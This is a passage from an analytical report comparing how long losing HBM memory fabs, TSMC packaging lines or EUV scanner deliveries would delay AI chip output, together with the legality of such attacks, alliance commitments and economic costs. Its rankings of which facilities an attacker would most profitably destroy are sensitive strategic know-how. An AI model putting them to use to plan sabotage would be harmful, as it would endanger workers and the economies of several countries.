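Replacing the lost two-thirds of world supply would take about four years if the industry could restore 4 percent of world supply each quarter, about the pace at which shipments grew in the third quarter of 2026. Governments would push for a faster pace, and HBM output would probably recover first. But the replacement fabs would need EUV scanners, which are also scarce, and much of the industry's engineering talent is in South Korea.

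### Building accelerators with less memory

Designers can stretch a limited supply of HBM faster than memory makers can expand it, most simply by using shorter stacks. Nvidia's B200 has eight stacks of 8 dies, and its B300 has eight stacks of 12. Both read memory at about 8 terabytes a second, because the speed depends on the number of stacks, not their height. The 96 dies in one B300 are therefore enough for one and a half B200s.

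Using shorter stacks would therefore offset the loss of up to a third of the HBM supply if the only goal were to make the same number of accelerators. Nvidia could probably make the change within months for a chip it had already sold with shorter stacks. A newer chip such as Rubin might need a new round of testing.

Each accelerator would be less useful, by an amount that depends on the work. Training would suffer least because it often depends more on calculation than on memory capacity, although a large model would have to be split across more chips. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of memory, both for the model's weights and for each user's conversation. If memory capacity is the limit, 1.5 million accelerators with two-thirds of the memory can serve no more users than 1 million full ones, and they would use more electricity.

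Designers could also replace HBM in some chips with phone or graphics memory, as they might after losing CoWoS. These types of memory need no stacking and yield far more gigabytes per wafer. Switching to them would be the natural response to losing the stacking lines, since the fabs would have wafers to spare. It would help much less if the fabs were lost, because the redesigned chips would then compete with phones and PCs for the little ordinary memory left. A new memory interface also requires a new chip design, which usually takes a year or more, although some existing gaming and inference chips could fill part of the gap sooner.

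Even in the worst case, shorter stacks and converted production lines could together make up for much of the lost supply. If South Korea lost every memory fab, Micron's 18 percent of HBM could supply about 27 percent of the planned number of accelerators using shorter stacks. That would rise to about 75 percent once Micron had converted half of its ordinary lines, though each accelerator would have less memory than planned. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that Micron loses nothing, that tools arrive on time, and that governments let AI take memory from almost every other industry.

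### The 2013 fire at SK Hynix's plant in China

A fire on September 4, 2013, at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, is the best real test of a large loss of memory chip supply. The plant made almost a sixth of the world's DRAM and half of SK Hynix's, according to *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (Wang, 2013).

SK Hynix restarted part of the plant after three days, but *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage* (Kuo, 2013) describes a month-long stop in production, so the first restart probably yielded little. The plant normally processed 130,000 wafers a month, but it had capacity for only 30,000 in October and 70,000 in November, with a target of 100,000 for December. SK Hynix was on course for full capacity by mid-January, and Kuo expected the plant's chip output to return to normal in early March, six months after the fire. That was at the long end of the three to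 six months that DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research arm, had reported soon after the fire.

Prices rose immediately. Digitimes reported that DRAM on the open market went up more than 30 percent in less than two weeks. Contract prices, which analysts had expected to fall, had risen nearly 20 percent by December.

The amount of memory lost was modest. Kuo puts the one-month fall in world supply at 10 percent. Chai, in *Global 4Q13 DRAM capacity to reduce 5.7%*, estimated that fourth-quarter world capacity would be 5.7 percent below the third quarter's. The monthly shortfalls add up to at most about 300,000 wafers, a little over two months of the plant's output or 12 days of the world's.

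SK Hynix recovered quickly because the rest of the company was intact. It replaced some of the burned machines with ones from another of its plants and sent hundreds of experts to help. Its South Korean plants raised their DRAM output, partly by switching lines from flash memory. Equipment makers installed new tools in about three weeks instead of the usual four to six. The fire contaminated the cleanroom, but SK Hynix avoided rebuilding all of it.

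Most of that help would be unavailable if several South Korean plants were lost together. The losses would include the sister plants that supplied machines, staff and extra output after the 2013 fire, and equipment makers would face many urgent orders instead of one. If the world lost two-thirds of its DRAM output and recovered it steadily over four years, the total shortfall would be 30 to 40 times as large as the one after the fire.

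Losing even one plant would do more harm now than in 2013, when analysts expected memory prices to fall, a sign that supply was sufficient. In 2026, flash memory is scarce too, so switching flash lines to DRAM would cause another shortage. A repeat of the Wuxi fire would also matter more for AI if the plant made HBM, because no one has enough spare HBM to cover even 12 days of lost output.

### Helium and the 2026 Gulf conflict

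The 2026 war with Iran tested another way of stopping South Korea's memory fabs, by cutting off their helium supply. Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and no other gas does the job at a reasonable cost. Qatar produced about 30 percent of the world's helium until Iranian attacks halted its gas production and the Strait of Hormuz closed. South Korea looked especially exposed because it imported about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar, according to a Fitch Ratings report cited by Fortune (2026).

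South Korea lost its main source of helium, but there is no sign that its memory plants lost any output. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production after ten weeks. By July the United States had become the leading helium supplier to South Korea, Taiwan and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). When China temporarily banned helium exports that month, South Korea's presidential office expected no effect on the country's chipmakers because they had already switched most of their imports to US suppliers (Edaily, *靑 "중국 헬륨 수출금지, 국내 반도체 업계 영향 없어"*, 2026).

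The helium shortage was still affecting a range of industries in October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026). In November an expert told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Early in the war, SK Hynix had said that its stocks and varied suppliers left "almost no chance" of an effect. Companies have reasons to reassure investors, but the growth in DRAM shipments in the third quarter supports the claim, although a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

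Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, attribute chip makers' resilience mostly to money and storage. Chip companies use only about a quarter of the world's helium and earn enough to outbid nearly every other buyer, so the shortage fell on other buyers. Underground caverns also hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Recycling also helped. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of its helium and that Samsung has its own recycling system.

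AI companies already buy nearly all HBM, so they can't get more by outbidding other users. There is also no large reserve to draw on while the makers rebuild.

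## Which bottleneck would delay AI longest

Losing South Korea's memory fabs would probably delay AI chips longest, and losing TSMC's packaging lines would delay them almost as long. Losing new scanners would cause no delay in the first year, but from about the fourth year it would cause more delay each year than losing packaging. These estimates are rough, and some plausible changes to them would reverse the order. The bottlenecks differ more clearly in how much harm their loss would do outside AI.

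### One scale for packaging and memory

For packaging and memory, a simple estimate of the damage is

$$\text{months of output lost} = s \times (R - B)$$

Here $s$ is the average share of AI chip output still missing after substitution, $R$ is the recovery time in months, and $B$ is the number of months that inventory and work in progress would cover. A month of output means output at the monthly rate before the loss, so the estimate leaves out the growth that would have happened in the meantime.

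Work in progress only postpones the loss, because the production lines have to fill up again before deliveries return to normal. The formula includes losses only until the plants recover, so it understates each total by a little under a month.

### How long stocks would last

NVIDIA (2026) reported $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July, against a cost of sales of $24.1 billion for the quarter. At that rate, the inventory equaled 3.9 months of sales. A little of the inventory was for gaming and other products, but data centers brought in more than 90% of revenue.

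According to *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026), work in progress and raw materials made up 78 percent of Nvidia's inventory, up from 42 percent a year earlier, because the company was buying scarce memory for its Rubin chips well before it needed it. The finished products alone would have lasted less than a month.

How much of this stock is usable depends on whether packaging or memory production has stopped. Without packaging, loose dies and memory can't be made into accelerators. If half of the unfinished stock had already entered packaging, the usable part would cover about 2.4 months, or perhaps two after subtracting the chips that were inside the lost lines. Without new memory, Nvidia could still use its stored HBM, so four months is a fair guess. Both guesses assume other chip designers hold stocks like Nvidia's.

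Rapid growth shortens these periods. NVIDIA's results for the quarter that ended in October imply a cost of sales of about $29 billion. At that rate, July's inventory would have lasted only 3.2 months.

A rival that expects a cutoff can prepare by stockpiling, at least for memory. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese accelerator, uses four stacks, so that month's shipments could have supplied about 1.75 million of them.

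### Packaging and memory compared

The table applies the formula to the loss of all of TSMC's CoWoS lines and the loss of all of South Korea's memory fabs. In each case output recovers steadily, so the average share lost is half the initial share. From the start, independent packagers maintain 30 percent of packaging output, and Micron maintains 18 percent of HBM output.

| Loss | Recovery time (R) | Average share lost (s) | Covered by stocks (B) | Output lost |
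|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging, short recovery | 22 months | 35% | 2 months | 7 months |
| Packaging, long recovery | 36 months | 35% | 2 months | 12 months |
| Memory, short recovery | 24 months | 41% | 4 months | 8 months |
| Memory, long recovery | 48 months | 41% | 4 months | 18 months |

All of these inputs are assumptions. The two packaging times and the four-year recovery for memory are the rough estimates from earlier. The two-year recovery for memory is an optimistic guess that assumes governments would give HBM nearly all new memory capacity. The four-year recovery fits better with the estimate that Micron could restore about half of the HBM supply within 12 to 18 months by converting other lines.

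Losing high-bandwidth memory would delay AI longer than losing advanced packaging in both cases, though only barely when recovery is short. In the first 12 months, the two losses would have about the same effect, each removing five to six months of output. The packaging loss would take effect sooner, and the memory loss would be deeper. The difference in delay comes from the later years.

With shorter memory stacks, packaging could cause a longer delay than memory. If designers put a third less HBM in each accelerator from the start, the memory losses would fall to about four months and nine months, below those for packaging. The comparison then depends on whether the buyer needs a certain number of chips or a certain amount of memory. Changing a design also takes some months, so the actual memory losses would be somewhat higher.

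Losing only South Korea's stacking lines would have much the same effect as losing packaging. If replacing them took 18 to 30 months, the loss would equal 6 to 11 months of output.

### Scanners on a separate scale

The formula gives zero for a halt in scanner deliveries, because existing fabs would keep producing at least as much as before. The halt would reduce output only relative to what chipmakers had planned.

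The next table makes that comparison. In the first case, nobody delivers EUV scanners for four years. The installed scanners keep working, and production is affected after one year. Output as a share of the plan then falls by a fifth each year, because the number of scanners was due to grow by 25 percent a year. In the second case, TSMC loses all its CoWoS lines and rebuilds at the pace it had planned to expand, so capacity returns to its old level in 22 months but never catches up with the plan.

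| Year after the loss | Planned output lost without new scanners | Planned output lost without TSMC's CoWoS lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 30% | 35% |
| 4 | 45% | 30% |
| 5 | 55% | 25% |

Over four years, the packaging loss eliminates about 19 months of planned output and the scanner loss about 10. The scanner loss does more damage per year starting in the fourth year, but its total damage would take six or seven years to match that of the packaging loss. Few attackers could plan around a benefit that arrives so late, and projections of chip demand for 2032 are very unreliable.

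A shortage of spare parts would worsen the figures in the scanner column, and upgrades to existing scanners would improve them. The packaging figures are probably too pessimistic after the second year, because toolmakers would have a strong incentive to expand.

### How much of each input AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together accounted for over 90 percent of CoWoS and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of leading-edge logic. In a May 2026 announcement, however, it put their share of CoWoS at roughly 80 to 85 percent.

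The two CoWoS figures cover different periods. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show the four designers using 99 percent of supply in the first quarter of 2025, when packaging was scarcest, and then 83, 86 and 84 percent in the next three quarters as TSMC expanded. The 80 to 85 percent range refers to those later quarters. The share for the whole year was about 87 percent.

The remaining gap, between 87 percent and over 90, probably comes from different estimates of total supply. The quarterly method implies that the world had about 644,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity in 2025, of which the four designers used about 560,000. The estimate of over 90 percent uses a lower total, 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, because it counts capacity from about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had less. The same 560,000 wafers would be about 93 percent of that range's midpoint.

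According to Epoch AI, the remainder in each figure can include chips by designers it doesn't track, such as Microsoft and Meta, as well as unused capacity and errors in the estimates. AI's true share of CoWoS is therefore probably higher than the four designers' share. Some lines had spare capacity in mid-2025, but they ran an older version of the process, while the version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips needed stayed scarce.

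The four designers' share of high-bandwidth memory, by contrast, rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of their share of logic range from 10 to 12 percent, a difference too small to affect the argument. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 than all four designers used for AI chips.

### Damage outside AI

These shares indicate roughly how much of a loss would fall on AI. Of every ten CoWoS wafers lost, about nine would have gone into AI chips. The stacking lines for HBM are at least as specialized. Memory fabs are less specialized, processing about three wafers of ordinary memory for each wafer of HBM. If a loss of leading-edge logic were spread evenly over all customers, phones, computers and other products would lose about seven wafers for each one AI lost.

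In practice, the loss of logic capacity would not spread evenly, because AI companies could outbid other buyers. Suppose the world's leading-edge output fell from 100 wafers to 50 and AI buyers still got the 12 they had before. Other customers would get 38 instead of 88, a 57 percent cut. Even if AI's share had doubled since 2025, AI buyers would need only about half of the surviving output.

AI chip makers could afford to pay much more for logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies make up 13 to 14 percent of an AI chip's component cost, while memory accounts for 63 percent. If the price of logic dies tripled, component costs would rise by about 27 percent. Nvidia could absorb the increase and still have a gross margin of about 68 percent, down from 75. Phone makers, who are already struggling to pay for memory, could not match such prices for long.

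Outbidding other buyers would keep AI companies supplied only if enough compatible capacity survived. TSMC has about 90 percent of leading-edge capacity, so if it lost all of it, the remaining 10 percent would roughly equal what AI used in 2025. But AI now needs more than it did then, and designers would have to adapt their chips to another company's process. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck as AI chips move to 3-nanometer production. An attack on logic production would therefore have little effect on AI unless it was close to total, and it would do enormous harm to other industries either way.

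A halt in scanner deliveries would hurt the same industries more slowly. If AI companies kept expanding by buying capacity from others, the supply of chips for phones and computers would shrink while AI chip output was still growing.

Damage confined to AI would still be expensive. Nvidia's data center business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October, or about $36 billion a month. At that rate, seven months of lost output would be worth about $250 billion and 18 months about $650 billion, although higher prices for the remaining chips would offset part of the loss. TSMC, the memory makers and data center builders would lose sales too, and most of their shareholders have no connection to the project that alarmed the attacker.

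Attacking packaging would therefore delay AI the most relative to the harm it does to other industries. Attacking South Korea's memory fabs instead would, by these estimates, eliminate another one to six months of AI output, but it would also eliminate three-quarters of the world's supply of ordinary memory. The extra delay seems far too small to justify that damage, even for a government that cares little about other countries' economies.

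### Why losses do not add up

Once packaging has fallen to 30 percent of its earlier level, most of the memory cannot be packaged, so losing that memory too makes little difference.

If packaging took 36 months to recover and memory took 24, the packaging disruption alone would eliminate 12 months of output. The memory disruption would add only about half a month, because memory would be the scarcer input for only the first eight months, and only slightly. Adding the two separate estimates would give 20 months, which overstates the combined loss.

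If packaging recovered in 22 months and memory in 48, memory would be scarcer the whole time, so losing packaging as well would add nothing to the 18-month delay. A second loss adds delay only to the extent that it is deeper than the first or lasts longer.

The same reasoning applies to protecting a supply chain. A government that paid for spare packaging lines would get no extra accelerators from them while it lacked high-bandwidth memory.

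The exceptions are cases where one loss slows the recovery from another. Stacking memory and packaging accelerators involve similar work, so both industries would probably compete for the same toolmakers while rebuilding. Designers who lost access to CoWoS could switch to chips with ordinary memory, unless the memory fabs had been lost too. The biggest exception is scanners, because a country replacing lost fabs would need many of them. If ASML or its optics supplier were also lost, the fabs could not fully recover until scanner production recovered.

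### What the rankings turn on

The ranking depends on how soon the delay has to begin, how much capacity is lost, how much slack the industry has, and whether companies help one another rebuild. In the table, "scanners" means that new deliveries stop but installed machines keep running.

| Condition | Longest delay first |
|---|---|
| The delay must begin within a year | Packaging and memory about equal, scanners far behind |
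| Only the delay after the third year matters | Memory, scanners, packaging |
| A fifth of the capacity disappears | Memory, packaging, scanners |
| All of TSMC's, South Korea's or ASML's capacity disappears | Memory, packaging, scanners |
| Memory is scarcest, as in late 2026 | Memory, packaging, scanners |
| Memory is plentiful and scanners are scarce | Scanners, packaging, memory |
| Companies cooperate in rebuilding | Memory and packaging about equal, then scanners |
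| Companies do not cooperate | Memory, packaging, scanners |

Partial damage to any of the three targets would delay AI very little, so none is a good choice for an attacker who isn't confident of destroying nearly all of it. If a fifth of the world's HBM capacity disappeared and other lines replaced it within a year, the loss would be about 0.8 months of output. If a fifth of packaging capacity disappeared, planned growth would replace it in about six months, and the loss would be 0.4 months of output. If ASML delivered a fifth fewer scanners for a year, AI chip output would end up about two weeks behind plan.

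Spare capacity matters most in these partial cases. If memory makers had a fifth more capacity than they needed, losing a fifth of the HBM supply would barely affect AI. Losing all of South Korea's fabs would still remove 78 percent of the needed supply, instead of 82 percent. The row with scarce scanners therefore applies to moderate losses, and it could describe 2028 or 2029, when some investors expect a memory glut and Patel expects lithography to limit production.

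Cooperation is the hardest of the four to predict, and it accounts for much of the difference between the short and long recovery times. TSMC already welcomes rival packagers and would have good reason to share its methods with them after a disaster. Micron would have much less reason to help SK Hynix and Samsung, since its prices would rise every month they were out of production. The resin makers who helped in 1993 had spare capacity and risked little.

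AI companies may not cooperate with one another either. Nvidia reserves supply far in advance, mostly of memory in recent months, and this already keeps rival designers from getting enough capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Its commitments had reached $390 billion by mid-November, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Contracts of that size would help determine whose accelerators the surviving plants made, though not how many they could make. A designer without such contracts could face a much longer delay than the industry average.

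## Which countries would be hit, and what law and alliances say

The country hit would mainly be Taiwan for packaging, South Korea for memory, and the Netherlands or Germany for scanners. Any of these attacks would almost certainly be illegal, and all but the one on Taiwan would hit a country that has a defense treaty with the United States. These deterrents make such attacks much less likely but don't rule them out. They are weakest for Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips and has the vaguest American commitment to defend it.

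### The countries and their commitments

| Country | Role in AI chip supply | Defense commitments | Do both rivals buy from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Scanners | NATO, European Union | Yes, but China gets only older types |
| Germany | Optics for scanners | NATO, European Union | Yes, through the scanners |
| Taiwan | Logic and packaging | No treaty; an American law supports arms sales | Yes, but China can't get the most advanced AI chips |
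| South Korea | Memory | 1953 treaty with the United States | Yes, but China gets little high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | Packaging materials, some memory | 1960 treaty with the United States | Yes |
| United States | Chip design, chipmaking tools, some logic and memory | NATO and its Asian treaties | China buys some tools and less advanced chips |

To slow American AI, China would have to attack third countries that its own factories also buy from.

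If the United States attacked China's own plants to slow its AI program, it would be attacking a nuclear power on that country's own territory. The foreign companies that still sell to China are mostly in countries allied with or friendly to the United States, so Washington can ask those governments to stop the sales and has no reason to attack those companies' plants.

If a theft of model weights set off the crisis, China would most likely have stolen them from an American lab. The United States would then look for targets in China, and the question of attacking third countries would hardly arise. China would be more likely to consider attacking plants in third countries if it feared an American program that it could neither match nor steal.

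### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territory or independence of another state. The ban on threats matters because MAIM relies on them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it would be.

The UN Charter's ban on force has two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto that. Article 51 also preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how early this right begins. On the strictest view, the attack must already have started. Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The broadest view, which the United States adopted in 2002 and few other states accept, allows force against a grave danger before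 anyone knows when or where it will appear.

Only the broadest view could cover an attack on chip supply, because the attack would aim to stop a weapon that doesn't exist yet. States have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, though it never did. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. A reactor that could make material for a bomb is much closer to a weapon than a factory that makes memory chips.

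Self-defense is even harder to argue when the plant is in a third country, because that country has not attacked anyone. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled in Nicaragua v. United States that arming rebels in another country is not an armed attack, and selling chips to private companies is much further from one.

China would say that the ban does not apply to Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory and which few states recognize as a country. Many Western lawyers reply that the ban also protects a territory that has governed itself for decades. That argument is reasonable, but the UN has never settled the question. China would therefore have a legal excuse in Taiwan that it would lack in South Korea or the Netherlands.

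### Whether stealing a model is an armed attack

Almost no legal authority would treat the theft of a model as an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the best-known study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber theft and intelligence gathering do not qualify.

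Governments have behaved accordingly. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers whom officials linked to China had stolen the personnel records of about 22 million people, but it did not claim a right to respond with force. A closer parallel is the Soviet theft of American atomic bomb designs in the 1940s. The United States prosecuted the spies and executed two of them, but it did not attack the Soviet Union, even though the stolen designs were for the most destructive weapon in existence.

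Stealing an AI model is arguably different from stealing a bomb design, because the thief can use the model at once but would still have to build the bomb. If the thief used the model for a cyberattack that killed people or destroyed infrastructure, that might well be an armed attack. But the right of self-defense would then come from the cyberattack, not the theft, and the response would have to be necessary to stop the attack and proportionate to it. Destroying plants that make next year's chips would be unlikely to pass either test.

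The victim of a theft has other lawful responses, such as imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats. If the theft broke international law, the victim can also take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be illegal. It is unclear whether the theft would break international law, which has no general ban on peacetime spying. In any case, the victim may aim countermeasures only at the state responsible, so a theft by China would not justify action against Dutch or South Korean plants.

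### What neutral countries may sell

If the two rivals were already at war, the law of neutrality would protect countries that stayed out of it. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, neither side may attack a neutral country's territory. In return, the neutral government may not join the fighting, supply war materials, or let either side use its territory as a base. The government does not have to stop private companies from selling to the warring sides, so South Korea would keep its protection if a South Korean memory maker went on supplying American companies.

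A neutral government that restricts such sales must restrict them equally for both sides. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan already deny China some equipment or chips that they let American companies buy, and in a war China could call that a breach of neutrality. Some governments have argued that a neutral country may favor the victim of aggression, as the United States did when it armed Britain in 1941. Even if China were right, most lawyers would allow China only a proportionate response, such as a trade restriction.

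South Korea and Japan might not remain neutral for long, because both host American forces. If those forces fought from their bases, China could lawfully attack the bases. That would not make a commercial memory plant elsewhere in either country a lawful target.

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that Iran's bombardment, which reached well beyond American military sites, started an armed conflict with both host countries. An attack on a chip plant in a third country would likewise start an armed conflict with that country.

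### Whether a chip plant can be a lawful target

Separate rules govern what each side may attack during a war, whoever started it. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object may be attacked only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts this definition as binding on all states.

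Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* stresses that an attacker must apply the test to each object separately and cannot declare a whole industry a target. A plant that makes chips for missiles passes the first part of the test, even if nearly all its other chips go into phones. This could matter in Taiwan, where the armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles, as The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out.

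An attack on a plant that supplies only commercial AI companies is harder to justify. The attacker would need reliable evidence that the enemy intended to use the plant for military purposes. The possibility of an army one day using a model trained on the plant's chips would not be enough.

The second part of the test, that the attack offer a definite military advantage, is probably the larger obstacle. Weakening an economy or pushing a government to negotiate doesn't count. Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, the advantage need not be immediate but must be more than hypothetical. An attacker could argue that preventing a rival's superintelligence is the greatest military advantage imaginable, but to show that the advantage was definite, it would have to know that the project was close to success, needed chips not yet made, and could not get them elsewhere.

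These requirements affect the three bottlenecks differently. Packaging lines are the easiest to connect to a particular AI project, because nearly all their output goes into accelerators that ship within about two months. Memory fabs mostly make ordinary memory for civilian products. Targeting the plant that assembles scanners is the hardest to justify, because it would affect the supply of chips only after more than a year, and nobody could say who would have used those chips.

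The United States interprets the first part of the test more broadly than most countries and would allow attacks on industries that help pay for a war, such as oil exports. Most states and legal scholars reject this interpretation because nearly any business helps pay for a war. China could still cite it to defend an attack on TSMC, whose exports support Taiwan's economy and its defense budget.

Even if a plant is a lawful target, the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The plant's workers are civilians, so their deaths would count. If one building makes both military and civilian chips, the United States and Israel would not count the loss of its civilian part, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would. Lost income is not one of these harms, so most of the damage to the world economy would not count under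 this rule.

States do not always follow the law when choosing what to attack. Lawfare reports that Iran justified its strikes on data centers by claiming that the American military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Just Security found no public evidence of this, and an attacker in doubt must presume that a site is civilian. According to The Intercept (2026), Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to highlight the centers' role in supporting the enemy, which would not be a lawful reason to attack them.

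### What allies have promised

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* describes this as a joint pledge to assist any attacked member. Each member decides what help is necessary, and that help need not include force. NATO has invoked the article only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

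The destruction of a Dutch or German plant would qualify as an armed attack under Article 5 if NATO's members agreed on who was responsible. Covert sabotage might leave the attacker's identity in doubt for months, and the allies might then do little. That doubt would only partly protect an attacker, because the country with the most to gain from stopping production would be the first suspect.

America's commitment to NATO has become less certain. In April 2026 President Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance because it had not helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). A 2023 law forbids a president to withdraw without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. Even without the United States, an attacker would still face Britain and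 France, which both have nuclear weapons. Members of the European Union have also promised to help one another if attacked.

NATO's Article 5 does not cover Asia. South Korea and Japan rely on separate treaties, in which the United States declares that it would act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes. This wording is looser than NATO's, but American troops in both countries make it hard for the United States to stay out of a war there. South Korea hosts 28,500 American troops, according to Bloomberg's *Putin, Kim and the $4 Trillion Threat on Cold War’s Last Frontier* (2024).

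These treaties cover defense, so they do not oblige anyone to join an American attack on Chinese plants. Japan expects the United States to consult it before launching combat operations from bases in Japan. The Japanese government might well refuse, since China would probably retaliate against those bases.

Taiwan has had no defense treaty with the United States since 1980. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons and declares that any attempt to decide its future by force would be of grave concern to the United States. It does not commit American forces to fight. Presidents have mostly left open on purpose whether they would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

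American policy toward Taiwan became less clear during 2026. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Trump appeared to depart from the Six Assurances that President Reagan gave Taiwan in 1982. In June an American diplomat told Congress that the assurances still stood but gave no date for the next arms sale (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes American policy as in flux.

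Trump and Xi met again in September and did not discuss Taiwan in detail, according to *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* quotes the American ambassador to China as saying the policy had not changed. China therefore cannot be sure that the United States would stay out of a war over Taiwan, but it has more reason to hope so than if it attacked South Korea.

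### The "broken nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants. They argue that China's military could probably take the island even if the United States intervened, so they want to convince China that conquest would do it more harm than good.

Under McKinney and Harris's proposal, Taiwan would announce that TSMC's facilities would not survive an invasion, perhaps using an automatic mechanism so that China could not doubt the threat. Sweden had made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany. The United States and its allies would prepare to take in TSMC's engineers and to stop chip exports to China. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected its high-tech industries to come to a halt during a war. They also wanted the United States to reassure China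 that it did not support Taiwan's independence. They did not expect any single punishment to be enough.

Several critics doubt that the loss of TSMC would matter much to China's leaders. Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, summarizes a reply by Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who argues that the damage would be minor compared with the harm from the war itself. Cliff agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and that war would probably end them. Cliff adds that unification's value is mainly symbolic and that China's leaders might accept almost any loss to avoid losing Taiwan for good. He still thinks the threat of losing TSMC would help a little, but would rely mainly on the ability to defeat an invasion.

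Others think the threat would do harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the threat helps Chinese propagandists portray the United States as willing to sacrifice Taiwan, and could weaken Taiwanese people's will to resist. It also calls the destruction unnecessary, because captured fabs could not keep running without American equipment and support. The National Interest argues instead for a chip embargo on China, which would leave Taiwan with the chips it needs for its own defense.

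McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that Chinese engineers would probably find ways to run captured fabs eventually. As evidence that some influential people in China do think about the plants, he cites Chen Wenling, a well-known Chinese economist who called in 2022 for seizing TSMC to secure China's industry. McKinney now prefers a milder version of the threat. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV scanners in Taiwan, and he thinks involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible.

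McKinney and Harris argue that losing TSMC would hurt China badly enough to help deter an invasion. If so, China also has a strong reason not to destroy TSMC to slow American AI. But if their critics are right, that loss would not restrain a Chinese government that thought its survival was at stake.

McKinney points out that export controls reduce the shock of losing Taiwan's chips, because China has already had to learn to manage without them. The less China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose by destroying it. McKinney concludes instead that China may become more tempted to capture the plants, which would give it a reason to keep them intact. Both effects are plausible, but China would be more dangerous to the plants if it had given up hope of capturing them.

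### What the world economy would lose

The best-known cost estimates are for whole wars. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modeled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, and Bloomberg had earlier modeled a war between North and South Korea. The table shows the change in economic output in the first year.

| Economy | War over Taiwan | War in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | −3.9% ($4 trillion) |
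| Taiwan | −40% (assumed) | no separate figure |
| South Korea | −23% | −37.5% |
| Japan | −14.7% | no separate figure |
| China | −11% | −5.0% |
| European Union | −10.9% | no separate figure |
| United States | −6.6% | −2.3% |

In both wars, China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States. But the figures include losses from disrupted trade, blocked shipping and falling markets as well as chip shortages, so they greatly overstate the cost of losing chip plants alone.

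Bloomberg Economics' inputs allow a rough estimate for chips alone. Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62 percent of its supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. In its blockade scenario, Bloomberg Economics assumes that production falls nearly in step, by 60 percent for advanced electronics and 30 percent for products such as cars. The direct loss would therefore be between

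$$0.3 \times \$6\text{ trillion} = \$1.8\text{ trillion} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times \$6\text{ trillion} = \$3.6\text{ trillion}$$

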